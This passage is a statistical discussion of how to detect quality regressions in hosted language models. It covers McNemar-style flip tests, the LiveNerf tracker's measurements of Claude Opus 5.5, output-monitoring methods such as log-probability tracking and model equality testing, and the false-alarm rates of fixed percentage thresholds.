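Kübler and colleagues have a more basic objection, that anyone can change the size of a fall by changing which questions are on the panel. In the 1,000-question example, we could remove 400 questions that the model got right both times and 400 that it got wrong both times. All 100 flips would remain, so b would still be 62, c 38 and p about 0.01. But the score would now fall from 112 out of 200 to 88. The fall would grow from 2.4 percentage points to 12, or from 4.7 percent of the launch score, well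 inside a 10 percent band, to 21 percent, far outside it.

This is a strong argument against using a fixed percentage to decide whether a fall is real. It is a weaker argument against using one to decide whether a fall matters, provided the panel resembles the work users do. A panel of mostly borderline questions exaggerates how much worse the model has become for most purposes.

Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that never flip, based on the same arithmetic. They ran the 8-billion model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 exam-style questions, with the temperature at 0.3 to add some randomness. The model got 5,604 questions either right every time or wrong every time. The remaining questions accounted for 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by 4-bit weights and 1,662 of the 1,864 caused by the FP8 cache.

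The remaining flips, 14% and 11% of the total, came from questions that had looked stable. Missing them is a small loss when dropping those questions saves nearly half the cost. But a tracker such as LiveNerf might benefit from keeping some easy questions, because its panel has to be chosen before anyone knows what will go wrong. If a provider breaks something that the model used to do without fail, the failure will show up most clearly on those questions.

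### Applying the test to a hosted model

Kübler and colleagues tested downloadable models, mostly at temperature zero. They could rerun the original model at any time to measure how many answers flipped when the model had not changed. Someone tracking a hosted model may later lose access to the original, so they have to make those repeat runs at launch, before anyone suspects a problem.

Hosted models also vary more. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero, and saw accuracy differ by up to 15% between runs on some tasks. GPT-4o gave the same final answer all ten times on only half of a set of college mathematics questions. Those models are old now, and some current ones don't let the customer set the temperature.

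More recent runs show similar instability. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) compared two nearly identical runs of the model GLM on 401 database tasks. The results of 94 tasks flipped, 52 in one direction and 42 in the other. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in one run and 8 in the next, but its verdicts differed on 7 of the 18.

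McNemar's test remains valid despite this randomness. Suppose an unchanged model has a 70% chance of answering a certain question correctly. It has a 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, chance of being right first and wrong later, and the same chance of the reverse. The randomness makes flips more common but equally likely in either direction, so the false-alarm rate stays the same. However, the test becomes less able to detect a real fall in accuracy.

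The test assumes that flips on different questions are independent, like coin tosses. If one faulty server handles a large part of a run, many answers can go wrong together. The test may then detect a real fall that is over by the next day. Before declaring a regression, a tracker therefore needs runs from several different days. It also has to allow for the false alarms that build up when it repeats the test for months.

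*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs. In a retest, its score dropped by more than the spread of three earlier runs, while Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.5 showed no such drop. The researchers could not tell whether the hosted model had changed or whether three runs had been too few to capture its usual variation.

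More runs help, as long as the tester doesn't count each repeat as a new question. Copying the same 100 flips ten times would make p much smaller without adding any information. Kübler and colleagues average the repeats, giving each question one score between 0 and 1 at launch and another now. They take the difference for each question, reverse the signs at random many thousands of times, and count how often the average fall is at least as large as the observed one. They tried this on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, with 24 runs per question at non-zero temperature. The test raised no alarm for a plain repeat or an FP8 cache, but it flagged a fall of 7 points after they cut the amount of text the model could handle.

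Wang estimates that averaging lowers the difference needed for significance on HumanEval from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging removes only what he calls prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to a given question. Data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, remains. Someone tracking the model can ignore data noise when claiming only that it now does worse on their panel of questions, but has to account for it when claiming that the model has got worse at programming.

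A small p-value also doesn't show whether users would notice the fall. Kübler and colleagues accept that a slightly less accurate model may be worth having if it is much cheaper to run. It helps to report a range for the fall alongside the p-value. In the 1,000-question example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.4 points. Someone who had decided in advance that a fall of less than 1 point doesn't matter could conclude that the model had probably got worse, but not yet that the fall was large enough to matter.

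## A preregistered tracker: LiveNerf's measurements of Claude Opus 5.5

LiveNerf, NinjaHawk's open-source tracker, applies this kind of statistical reasoning to one hosted model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic released the model on 22 September 2026, and LiveNerf began collecting answers about two and a half days later, on 24 September. On 27 October, after 34 days of uninterrupted collection, NinjaHawk reported no statistically significant evidence that the model had got worse.

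NinjaHawk preregistered the rule for declaring a change, fixing it before seeing the results. The rule requires 99% confidence, so an unchanged model should cause a false alarm in about one comparison in a hundred. Many researchers use 95%, but a tracker compares the model with its baseline repeatedly, and each comparison can cause a false alarm. Over three comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 14% with a 95% rule and at most 3% with a 99% rule. The stricter rule also makes the tracker miss more real declines.

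### Choosing 78 questions from 2,336

LiveNerf started with 2,336 questions from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro, competition mathematics, and the 2025 and 2026 AIME exams. It tested Opus 5.5 on each question four times. The model got about 93% right on the first attempt, and on roughly 97% of the questions it was either right every time or wrong every time.

LiveNerf kept 78 questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, because questions with the same result every time cost money and reveal little about small changes. Each daily run is a thirtieth as long as a run of the full set.

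Four answers per question sort the questions only roughly. If the model has an 80% chance of getting a question right, it will get all four answers right 41% of the time, and LiveNerf will discard a useful question. If the chance is 95%, it will get at least one answer wrong 19% of the time, and an easy question will get onto the panel. Neither mistake biases the later comparisons, as long as the baseline comes from fresh answers, not the screening answers.

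A bigger drawback of discarding so many questions is that the tracker can miss later flips in them. Kübler and colleagues dropped just under half of their questions based on ten runs and missed 11% to 14% of later flips. LiveNerf dropped 97% based on four runs, so it may be missing a larger share.

LiveNerf also runs 12 control questions every day. NinjaHawk doesn't explain how the project chose them, but a control is usually meant to separate a fault in the experiment from the effect under study. If the control score and the main score collapsed on the same day, a broken connection or marking program would be a likelier cause than a subtle loss of ability. Twelve questions are too few to show much more than that. Even if the model answered all of them correctly once a day for ten days, its true failure rate on those questions could still be as high as 2.5%.

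LiveNerf sends every question through the same pinned version of Claude Code's command-line program, with the same prompts, settings and marking each time. Otherwise, the score might fall only because Anthropic had updated the software on NinjaHawk's computer. But ordinary users do install updates, so if one made Claude Code worse, as happened in spring 2026, they would notice and LiveNerf's score would not change. The raw logs are public, so anyone can mark the answers again, and there is also a public list of deviations from the plan.

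### Thirty days of scores

LiveNerf groups its daily runs into ten-day windows. The first window is what NinjaHawk calls the launch-period baseline.

| Window | Dates in 2026 | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (standard error) | Median output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 24 September – 3 October | 58.4% | baseline | 588 |
| Days 11–20 | 4 – 13 October | 59.2% | +0.7 (1.8) | 606 |
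| Days 21–30 | 14 – 23 October | 57.1% | −1.5 (1.8) | 594 |

The accuracy is far below the 93% of the screening because LiveNerf picked questions that the model finds hard to get right consistently. (The last change is 1.5 points although subtracting the two accuracies gives 1.3. LiveNerf may average the answers differently for the two figures. The gap is too small to matter here.)

A difference must be about 2.6 standard errors, or 4.6 points, to give 99% confidence in a change in either direction. The fall in the second comparison was less than one standard error, and an unchanged model would show a fall at least that large about one time in five. Averaging the two later windows reduces the fall to 0.4 points.

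This is weaker than evidence that nothing happened. The 99% confidence interval for days 21–30 runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 3. NinjaHawk puts the minimum detectable effect at about 6.6 points per window and says that a smaller change could be real and still escape. (On the full set of 2,336 questions, the same loss would look much smaller, because the panel consists of the questions most likely to change.)

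More days of data would help, but even if LiveNerf ran for years and pooled all the later answers, the minimum detectable effect would not fall below about 4.7 points. Every comparison uses the same ten-day baseline, which can no longer be extended, so the noise in it would remain.

The long baseline can also hide part of an early decline. If the model had permanently lost 6 points from day 8, the last three days of the baseline would have included the loss. This would have lowered the baseline by 1.8 points, and later windows would have shown a fall of only 4.2. According to NinjaHawk, complaints about a new model tend to start after a week or two, so many users would want a tracker to find a change at about that time.

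NinjaHawk planned to stop after 30 days but extended the series to 45. The report of 27 October came four days into the third comparison window, which was due to close on 2 November, and the series was due to end on 7 November. The last five days are only half a window, so a comparison based on them alone would be noisier than the others.

### Reducing the effort on purpose

If a tracker finds no change, the model may be stable or the tracker may be too insensitive. To find out which, NinjaHawk ran positive controls, tests in which the experimenter makes a known change and checks whether the instrument detects it. In two of them, LiveNerf lowered the model's reasoning effort, once from high to medium and once from high to low. In a third, it replaced Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.

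| Deliberate change | Change in accuracy, in points (standard error) | Change in output tokens | Rough chance that a ten-day window would catch a fall this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | −4.2 (3.9) | −26% | 30–40% |
| Low effort | −8.3 (4.5) | −62% | over 95% |
| Opus 5 | −3.8 (6.3) | about −23% | 25–35% |

The last column is calculated from the windows' standard error of 1.8 points. The calculation assumes that each measured fall equals the true fall, which is doubtful when the standard errors are so large.

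None of the three falls in accuracy reached 99% confidence. At low effort the model produced less than half as many tokens, but its accuracy fell by only 1.8 standard errors. LiveNerf would have needed a fall of nearly 12 points to declare a change. These tests were noisier than the ten-day windows, so they don't show that the daily tracking would fail too. A full window would very probably detect a switch to low effort if the switch really lowers accuracy by 8 points, but it would miss a switch to medium effort more often than not.

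In spring 2026, Claude Code's users objected to a switch from high to medium, and a change of that size could easily pass for noise on LiveNerf's panel.

The token counts were much clearer. Effort directly controls how much the model writes while it thinks, but it affects the score only when thinking less turns a right answer into a wrong one. A token count also carries more information than a right-or-wrong mark, because one correct answer can take 400 tokens and another 800. A change like that appears in the count long before it appears in the accuracy.

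During the 30 days, the median token count stayed within about 3% of its baseline of 588. If the percentages in the table apply to the median, medium effort would have lowered it to about 435 and low effort to about 223. The steady count suggests more strongly than the accuracy scores do that Anthropic did not quietly reduce the effort behind the "high" setting, at least on the requests that LiveNerf sent. It also partly answers Maier's complaint that the buyer cannot see how hard the model is working, because the number of tokens indicates effort even when the reasoning is hidden.

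It is only a partial answer, though. LiveNerf freezes its settings, so if Anthropic changed the default and left the "high" setting alone, LiveNerf's counts would stay the same while users on the default got shorter reasoning. The median is also a poor guide to faults that affect a minority of requests. If one answer in ten used half the usual reasoning, the median would hardly move. NinjaHawk suggests watching the distribution of token counts, which would show a cluster of unusually short answers. NinjaHawk's write-up gives no standard errors for the token changes, so anyone setting up a tracker to raise alarms on them would first have to measure how much they vary from day to day.

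A model's token count can fall without its answers getting worse, and a decline in quality can leave the count unchanged or even raise it. In spring 2026, VentureBeat reported complaints that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code had become less capable and also "more wasteful with tokens". On a short exam question, a model that thinks less uses fewer tokens. On a long programming task, it may make a hasty mistake and then use many more tokens repairing it, so the total could rise. LiveNerf's finding that less effort means fewer tokens applies to the kind of question in its test.

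### Swapping in the older model

Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026, sixty days before Opus 5.5. With Opus 5 in place of Opus 5.5, the score on LiveNerf's panel fell by 3.8 points with a standard error of 6.3, so Opus 5 might have been anywhere from 16 points worse on this panel to 8 points better. The result was this uncertain even though Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the newer model "a major step up from Opus 5" and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists gains in mathematical and scientific reasoning, the subjects of much of the panel.

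Part of the problem was a lack of data. There were a twelfth as many answers as in the ten-day windows, and the standard error was 3.5 times as large, about what one would expect from the smaller sample. NinjaHawk notes that the windows have more samples but says the project hasn't shown that they could detect a difference of this size either.

The choice of questions probably contributed too. LiveNerf selected its panel from questions that Opus 5.5 answered unreliably, and left out more than two thousand others, most of which Opus 5.5 had answered correctly every time. Opus 5 could fail a hundred of those without lowering its LiveNerf score, so the panel makes the two models look more alike than they are. It might also understate damage to Opus 5.5, if the damage made the model unreliable on questions it used to answer correctly every time.

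The kind of question also limits what the panel can detect. Much of Anthropic's advertising is about better performance on long programming jobs, and many user complaints are about behavior. Maier records that within a week of Opus 5's release, people were saying that it buried answers in explanation and rewrote large parts of a program to fix a small bug. A model could do both and still answer a multiple-choice chemistry question correctly. NinjaHawk accepts that the panel doesn't directly measure coding agents or long conversations, and hopes to add more specific tests.

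NinjaHawk sensibly concludes from the failed swap test that nobody should use an instrument to rule out a substitution it can't reliably detect. That applies to the accuracy score, but token counts are better evidence. Opus 5 used about 23% fewer tokens than Opus 5.5 on the same questions, and the daily runs showed no comparable drop. However, medium effort reduced the count by nearly the same amount, so a drop of a quarter in the median would show that something had changed but wouldn't identify the cause.

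The size of the token difference also depends on the task. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported Anthropic's claim that typical workloads cost about 40% less than with Opus 5, partly because of lower prices and partly because Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens. On LiveNerf's panel, it used about 30% more tokens. Both can be true, since the panel contains the questions that Opus 5.5 struggles with, and a model may well think longest about those. A tracker therefore has to measure its token baseline on its own questions rather than rely on the provider's figures for ordinary work.

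### Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions

NinjaHawk also reviewed 80 questions, the 78 on the panel and two that the project excluded. Eight had official answers that looked wrong, and around 30 were ambiguous.

Those rates are high for well-known benchmarks, but the way LiveNerf selected its questions explains much of this. It looked for questions on which the model's answers varied. Answers may vary because a question is hard, or because two answers are defensible and the official key accepts only one, so LiveNerf collected both kinds. It would have discarded many other faulty questions as too hard, because a model that always gives the correct answer scores zero on all four attempts if the key is wrong.

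Bad questions make the tracker less sensitive to changes in ability. On an ambiguous question, the score changes when the model switches from one reasonable reading to another, even if its ability stays the same. Where the answer key is wrong, a model that gets worse may even gain marks. But bad questions don't make a false alarm more likely. The tracker uses the same key in every window, so an unchanged model should lose about the same number of marks each time.

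Suppose, pessimistically, that 40 questions are sound, that the 30 ambiguous ones don't measure ability at all, and that scores on the eight with wrong keys rise by as much as they should fall. A real loss of 10 points on every question would then lower the panel's score by only about 4 points. A 6.6-point fall in the score would require a loss of about 16 points on the sound questions. The real distortion is probably smaller, because an ambiguous question can still partly test skill.

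NinjaHawk nevertheless kept the panel frozen, documented the problems and provided a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result to check how much the suspect questions affect it. Removing those questions from the main score partway through would have changed the measurement that the baseline depends on. It would also have let NinjaHawk influence the result by choosing which of the 30 arguably ambiguous questions to drop. The better time for an audit is between the screening and the first day of the baseline, when there are no results to influence. That is hard to do if tracking is to start within days of a launch, because somebody has to check graduate-level science and competition mathematics by hand while the model may already be changing.

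## Watching the outputs instead of the score

A benchmark score discards most of what a model returns. In LiveNerf's swap test, for example, token counts gave better evidence of the switch to Opus 5 than accuracy did. Some researchers therefore argue that a tracker should first test whether the outputs have changed, and only then whether they are worse. A model can't get worse unless its outputs change, but many changes are improvements or affect nobody.

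One way to look for a change is to measure writing style. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had language models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and scored each text for features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They then checked whether two sets of texts came from the same model with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and not just averages. The test could tell OpenAI's older models apart, but it needed thousands of generated texts per model. More recent methods need only a few tokens.

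### One letter in, one token out

Some providers return log probabilities with each chosen token. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. They can reveal a shift too small to change the text, because they show how probable each of these tokens was as well as which one was chosen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to monitor hosted models.

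1. Send the model the single letter "x". Request one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the likeliest 5 to 20 tokens.
2. Repeat this every hour. The values vary even when nothing has changed, because of the rounding errors that also make an unchanged model's answers flip.
3. Take two adjacent windows of 24 replies, about a day each, and average each token's log probability within each window. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
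4. Calculate the average gap between the two windows, S.
5. Declare a suspected change if S is above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average, taken over 100 values.

The formula for S is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) ÷ k

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the two windows, and k is the number of different tokens that appeared. Suppose three tokens average −0.9, −1.6 and −2.5 on one day and −1.0, −1.3 and −2.7 on the next. The gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so S is 0.2, well short of an alarm. For S to reach 1.0, a typical token's probability has to rise or fall by a factor of about 2.7.

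The prompt doesn't have to test any skill. Retraining or quantizing a model usually changes all its weights, which affects its reply even to a prompt as simple as "x".

To compare this method with others, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They trained some versions for 1 to 512 more steps, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They measured how well each method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones.

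| Method | Area under the curve (95% interval) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Model Equality Testing is an earlier method that compares longer pieces of text. The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The area under the curve is the chance that a method gives a higher reading for a randomly chosen altered model than for an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

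The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so log probability tracking may not be much better overall than the algebra questions, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. It was also far better at finding small changes. It reached an area of 0.9 when the researchers had deleted one weight in 1,024, compared with one in 16 for the algebra questions and half the weights for Model Equality Testing.

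None of these figures measures how well a method detects a regression. Even for the algebra questions, the researchers averaged the absolute change in accuracy on each question, so a question the model now answered better counted as much as one it answered worse. The area also summarizes performance over every possible threshold, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate of the rule in step 5, which the researchers used only on live services.

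### What the live monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. (An endpoint here is one provider's service for one model.) They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, even though users might expect these to be the most stable because anyone can download the weights. The imbalance is only partly explained by the fact that most of the endpoints served open-weight models. The endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own closed models, showed one change in a combined 9.7 years of monitoring, while the others showed 36 in about 33 years.

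The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The 37 suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and at least one was probably trivial. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens' text changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

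The rule may also have missed some changes. In the laboratory the method could often detect a single step of extra training, but the live rule does not flag any shift with S below 1.0. It also compares each day only with the day before, not with launch, so a change phased in over several weeks might not trigger it.

### When the provider returns only text

Chauvin and colleagues requested log probabilities from 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, and only 164 (23%) returned them. Those 164 included xAI's models and several of OpenAI's. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

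Model Equality Testing needs only text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten continuations of each of 25 snippets from Wikipedia, both from a provider and from a trusted copy of the model. They measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both have the same character. If the provider is serving the same model, its continuations should resemble the trusted ones about as closely as the trusted ones resemble each other. The test statistic is

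distance = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

To check whether a distance could be due to chance, a tester can repeatedly shuffle all the continuations into two new sets and count how often the distance between them is at least as large as the original. In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test typically detected the alteration 77% of the time.

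In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. The outputs of eleven endpoints differed from those of Meta's published weights. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version, so running the model in 16 bits was not enough to fail. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed and all of Together AI's passed. The researchers disclosed that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and said that no provider saw the results before publication. Each audit cost less than $1. Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model to compare against, but a tracker could use continuations saved on launch day instead.

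A newer method needs much less text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose the log probabilities of the top two tokens differ by d. At temperature T, ignoring all other tokens, the model picks the leading one with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T))

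When two tokens are exactly tied, each has a 50% chance of being picked. If a tiny update gives one a lead of 0.01, its probability at T = 1 rises only to 50.25%, a change that would take thousands of samples to notice. At T = 0.001 it rises to 99.995%. On an ordinary prompt, where one token already leads by 1, the model picks that token practically every time at T = 0.001, both before and after the update. A low temperature therefore makes prompts with near-ties extremely sensitive to change, but makes other prompts almost useless for detecting it.

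The tester tries very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps five that don't always produce the same first token. Rounding errors make such prompts surprisingly common, and finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services tested. The tester then samples each of the five 50 times for a baseline. A later check takes only three samples of each, or 15 requests. On an expanded set of altered models, this method reached an area under the curve of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest competing method that used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

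Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if the average difference from the baseline stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. One change matched a notice in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. This is better evidence than the earlier study had, because the provider confirmed the change.

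The results may not carry over to the models that attract the most complaints. The survey covered 131 endpoints, about three-quarters of which had usable border inputs, but left out any that charged more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. That excludes a model like Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The method also requires a low temperature, which some current models don't let customers set, and access to the first token, which ruled out two endpoints on Amazon's cloud that hid the model's reasoning.

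*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about current closed models. It describes a test meant to catch resellers who charge for one model and serve a cheaper one. The test uses five prompts that ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors, and runs each prompt 50 times. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Among 16 models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test clearly separated nearly every pair, including pairs from the same company. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models with cost estimates.

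A tracker could use the same test, with launch-day choices as the reference, to check for the kind of secret swap that LiveNerf's accuracy score couldn't reliably detect, although Miao and colleagues did not test Opus 5 against Opus 5.5. A swap is a much larger change than a little extra training. Because Miao and colleagues turned the models' thinking off or down to its lowest setting, the test would reveal little about a cut in reasoning effort at higher settings.

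### A running bet against "no change"

An hourly monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per test would raise more than one false alarm a day on an unchanged model. To limit false alarms, log probability tracking uses a threshold of 12 standard deviations, which the researchers chose without deriving it from a target false-alarm rate.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used a test whose false-alarm rate stays bounded however often the tester looks. It works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The bettor starts with $1. In each round, the old and new models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program marks each answer from 0 to 1, for example for how toxic it is. A small neural network, trained only on earlier rounds, turns each mark into a number φ between −½ and ½. The bettor's money is then multiplied by

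1 + φ(old model's mark) − φ(new model's mark)

If the two models behave alike, the two values of φ are equal on average, so the expected multiplier is 1 and no strategy can make money on average. If the models differ, the network can learn the difference, and the money tends to grow.

The tester raises the alarm when the bettor has $20. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game goes on. The tester can therefore check after every answer and stop at any time without pushing the total risk of a false alarm above 5%. If the models differ and the money grows by 10% a round, the alarm comes after 32 rounds.

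Richter and colleagues also added a tolerance, ε, by dividing each multiplier by e^ε. With ε at 0.01, the bettor loses about 1% a round unless the models differ enough to offset this. As with a fixed band, the tester decides beforehand how large a change matters, but the tolerance keeps the limit on false alarms.

The researchers tried the test on three open models whose safety training they had partly undone. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, using at most 2,000 answers. False alarms stayed below 5% for all three models.

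To use the test on a hosted model, the tester has to save a large stock of answers at launch, because each round uses up an answer from the old model. The tester also needs a program that can score the behavior in question. Richter and colleagues warn that the test can miss an isolated change, such as a backdoor that only certain prompts activate.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which applies related statistics to live services. It sends 800 short requests every few hours, compares the replies with a baseline and adds up the evidence over time. After an alarm, the latest replies become the new baseline. In trials on models the team ran itself, the monitor detected a new model version, different serving software and quantization at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature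 from 0.7 to 0.6.

### A change is not a regression

In December 2025 Stability Monitor raised an alarm for a model hosted by the company Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The alarm was right that something had changed, but a change of hardware doesn't suggest that the model had become less capable. Miao and colleagues similarly found that overriding a model's configuration could make their test reject it, even though the model was the same.

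On some services the alarms are almost continuous. Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at several hosts in November 2025. Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while at the host DeepInfra nearly every check triggered an alarm. This difference is useful to anyone choosing a host, but an alarm that goes off at every check can't be used to identify the day the model got worse.

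Closed models have unstable backends too. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 values of a label that OpenAI attaches to some API responses to identify the backend configuration. Over two months they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names. The four dated versions each returned between 37 and 163 different labels. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that this much variation would defeat any method that treats a change in outputs as a change of model.

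However, they counted labels and did not compare outputs, and OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the labels cover. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025, they found no changes, even on a dated version of GPT-4o that later returned 129 labels. The two studies covered different months, so the backend might have been steadier in 2025. Most configurations may also produce nearly the same probabilities, or constant switching may have become part of the normal variation that the alarm rule uses as its baseline.

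Even when a shift is real and large, these measures can't show whether the outputs got better or worse. Swapping the two windows would change neither S nor the distance in Model Equality Testing, so an upgrade and its reversal would give the same values.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to lost ability. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on HumanEval's programming problems. For example, two versions of a Llama model both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, but their outputs were far apart because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. Similarly, the FP8 weights that Kübler and colleagues tested changed many answers without lowering accuracy.

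A test that scores behavior makes it easier to tell whether a model has got better or worse. In one trial, Richter and colleagues replaced Llama 3 with a model built for many languages, and the alarm usually went off within about 100 translations. The average translation score had risen from 0.17 to 0.30. The alarm would have been the same for a decline, but the tester could see from the scores that the model had improved.

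Whether an alarm is useful without showing if the model got better or worse depends on who receives it. A developer whose software relies on answers in an exact format may want to retest it after any change. Chauvin says in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are fine but that providers should disclose them so that users can check their own applications. For someone who wants to know whether a model has got worse, the alarm is only a reason to investigate.

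### A cheap alarm before an expensive benchmark

Those who favor monitoring outputs accept this limit and propose using the two approaches together. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running a cheap monitor often and investigating more thoroughly when it detects a change. Richter and colleagues describe their test as a screening tool to use before a full evaluation.

The main reason to watch the outputs instead of the score is cost. DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. At 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, a tracker that ran the benchmark only after an alarm would test each model about once a year. It would also make far fewer comparisons, so the benchmark itself would have fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

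An alarm also gives a date, which would help with an early decline that LiveNerf's ten-day baseline can partly hide. If an output monitor raised an alarm on day 8, the tester could compare all the answers from before that day with all those after it. This would be fair as long as the date came from the monitor, because a tester who chose the date by looking at the scores could pick the one that made the fall look largest.

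The tracker still has to pay for a precise baseline at launch. The savings also disappear on a service like DeepInfra's, where almost every check would lead to another benchmark run.

A more serious problem is that a monitor that reads only the first token can miss a regression that appears later in the output. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. A cut in reasoning effort might also leave the first token much the same, though a count of output tokens would probably reveal it. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize a prompt as odd as "x" and keep serving the old reply.

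Monitoring the API also misses faults in the product around the model, such as those in Claude Code in spring 2026. A tracker that ran its benchmark only after an API alarm would never have run it. To catch such faults, a tracker has to test through the product itself on a schedule, whether or not the API triggers an alarm.

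## What a 10 percent threshold flags and misses

Suppose a tracker applies Nerf Bench's 10 percent band to accuracy but not to tokens or cost. The model scores 60% at launch, so the alarm sounds when a later score is below 54%.

With 50 questions, the standard error of one run is up to √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 percentage points. The threshold is then less than one standard error below the launch score. Even if 60% is exactly the model's true accuracy, an unchanged model will trigger the alarm in about 19% of runs. (This uses the smooth normal curve. Counting whole questions, the chance of 26 or fewer right answers is 16%, and the chance of 27 or fewer is 23%.)

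The baseline is usually a single run too, so it is also noisy. The difference between the new score and 0.9 times the baseline has 1 + 0.9², or 1.81, times the variance of one run, which raises the false-alarm rate to about 26%.

| Questions | Standard error of one run (points) | False alarms, exact baseline | False alarms, one-run baseline | Real 3-point fall caught | Real 6-point fall caught | Real 9-point fall caught |
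|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 19% | 26% | 33% | 50% | 66% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 4% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.005% | 0.2% | 3% | 50% | 97% |

The last three columns give the share of single runs that trigger the alarm, assuming an exact baseline.

With 1,000 questions, false alarms almost disappear, but the tracker also becomes worse at catching a 3-point fall. A model whose true accuracy has dropped to 57% must score another 3 points lower by chance to trigger the alarm, which rarely happens with so many questions. The 50-question tracker catches the same fall in a third of runs, but it also raises the alarm in a fifth of runs when accuracy hasn't fallen.

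A real 6-point fall puts the model exactly on the threshold, so half of its runs land below it regardless of the number of questions. For the tracker to catch a decline 80% of the time, the true fall must be about 7.3 points with 1,000 questions, or 12 points with 50.

### Why a fixed panel is less noisy than this

These false-alarm rates are upper limits, because the standard formula treats each run as a fresh draw of questions. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model answers question i correctly. If the answers are independent, the variance of the score on a fixed set of N questions is

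variance = (1/N) × average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

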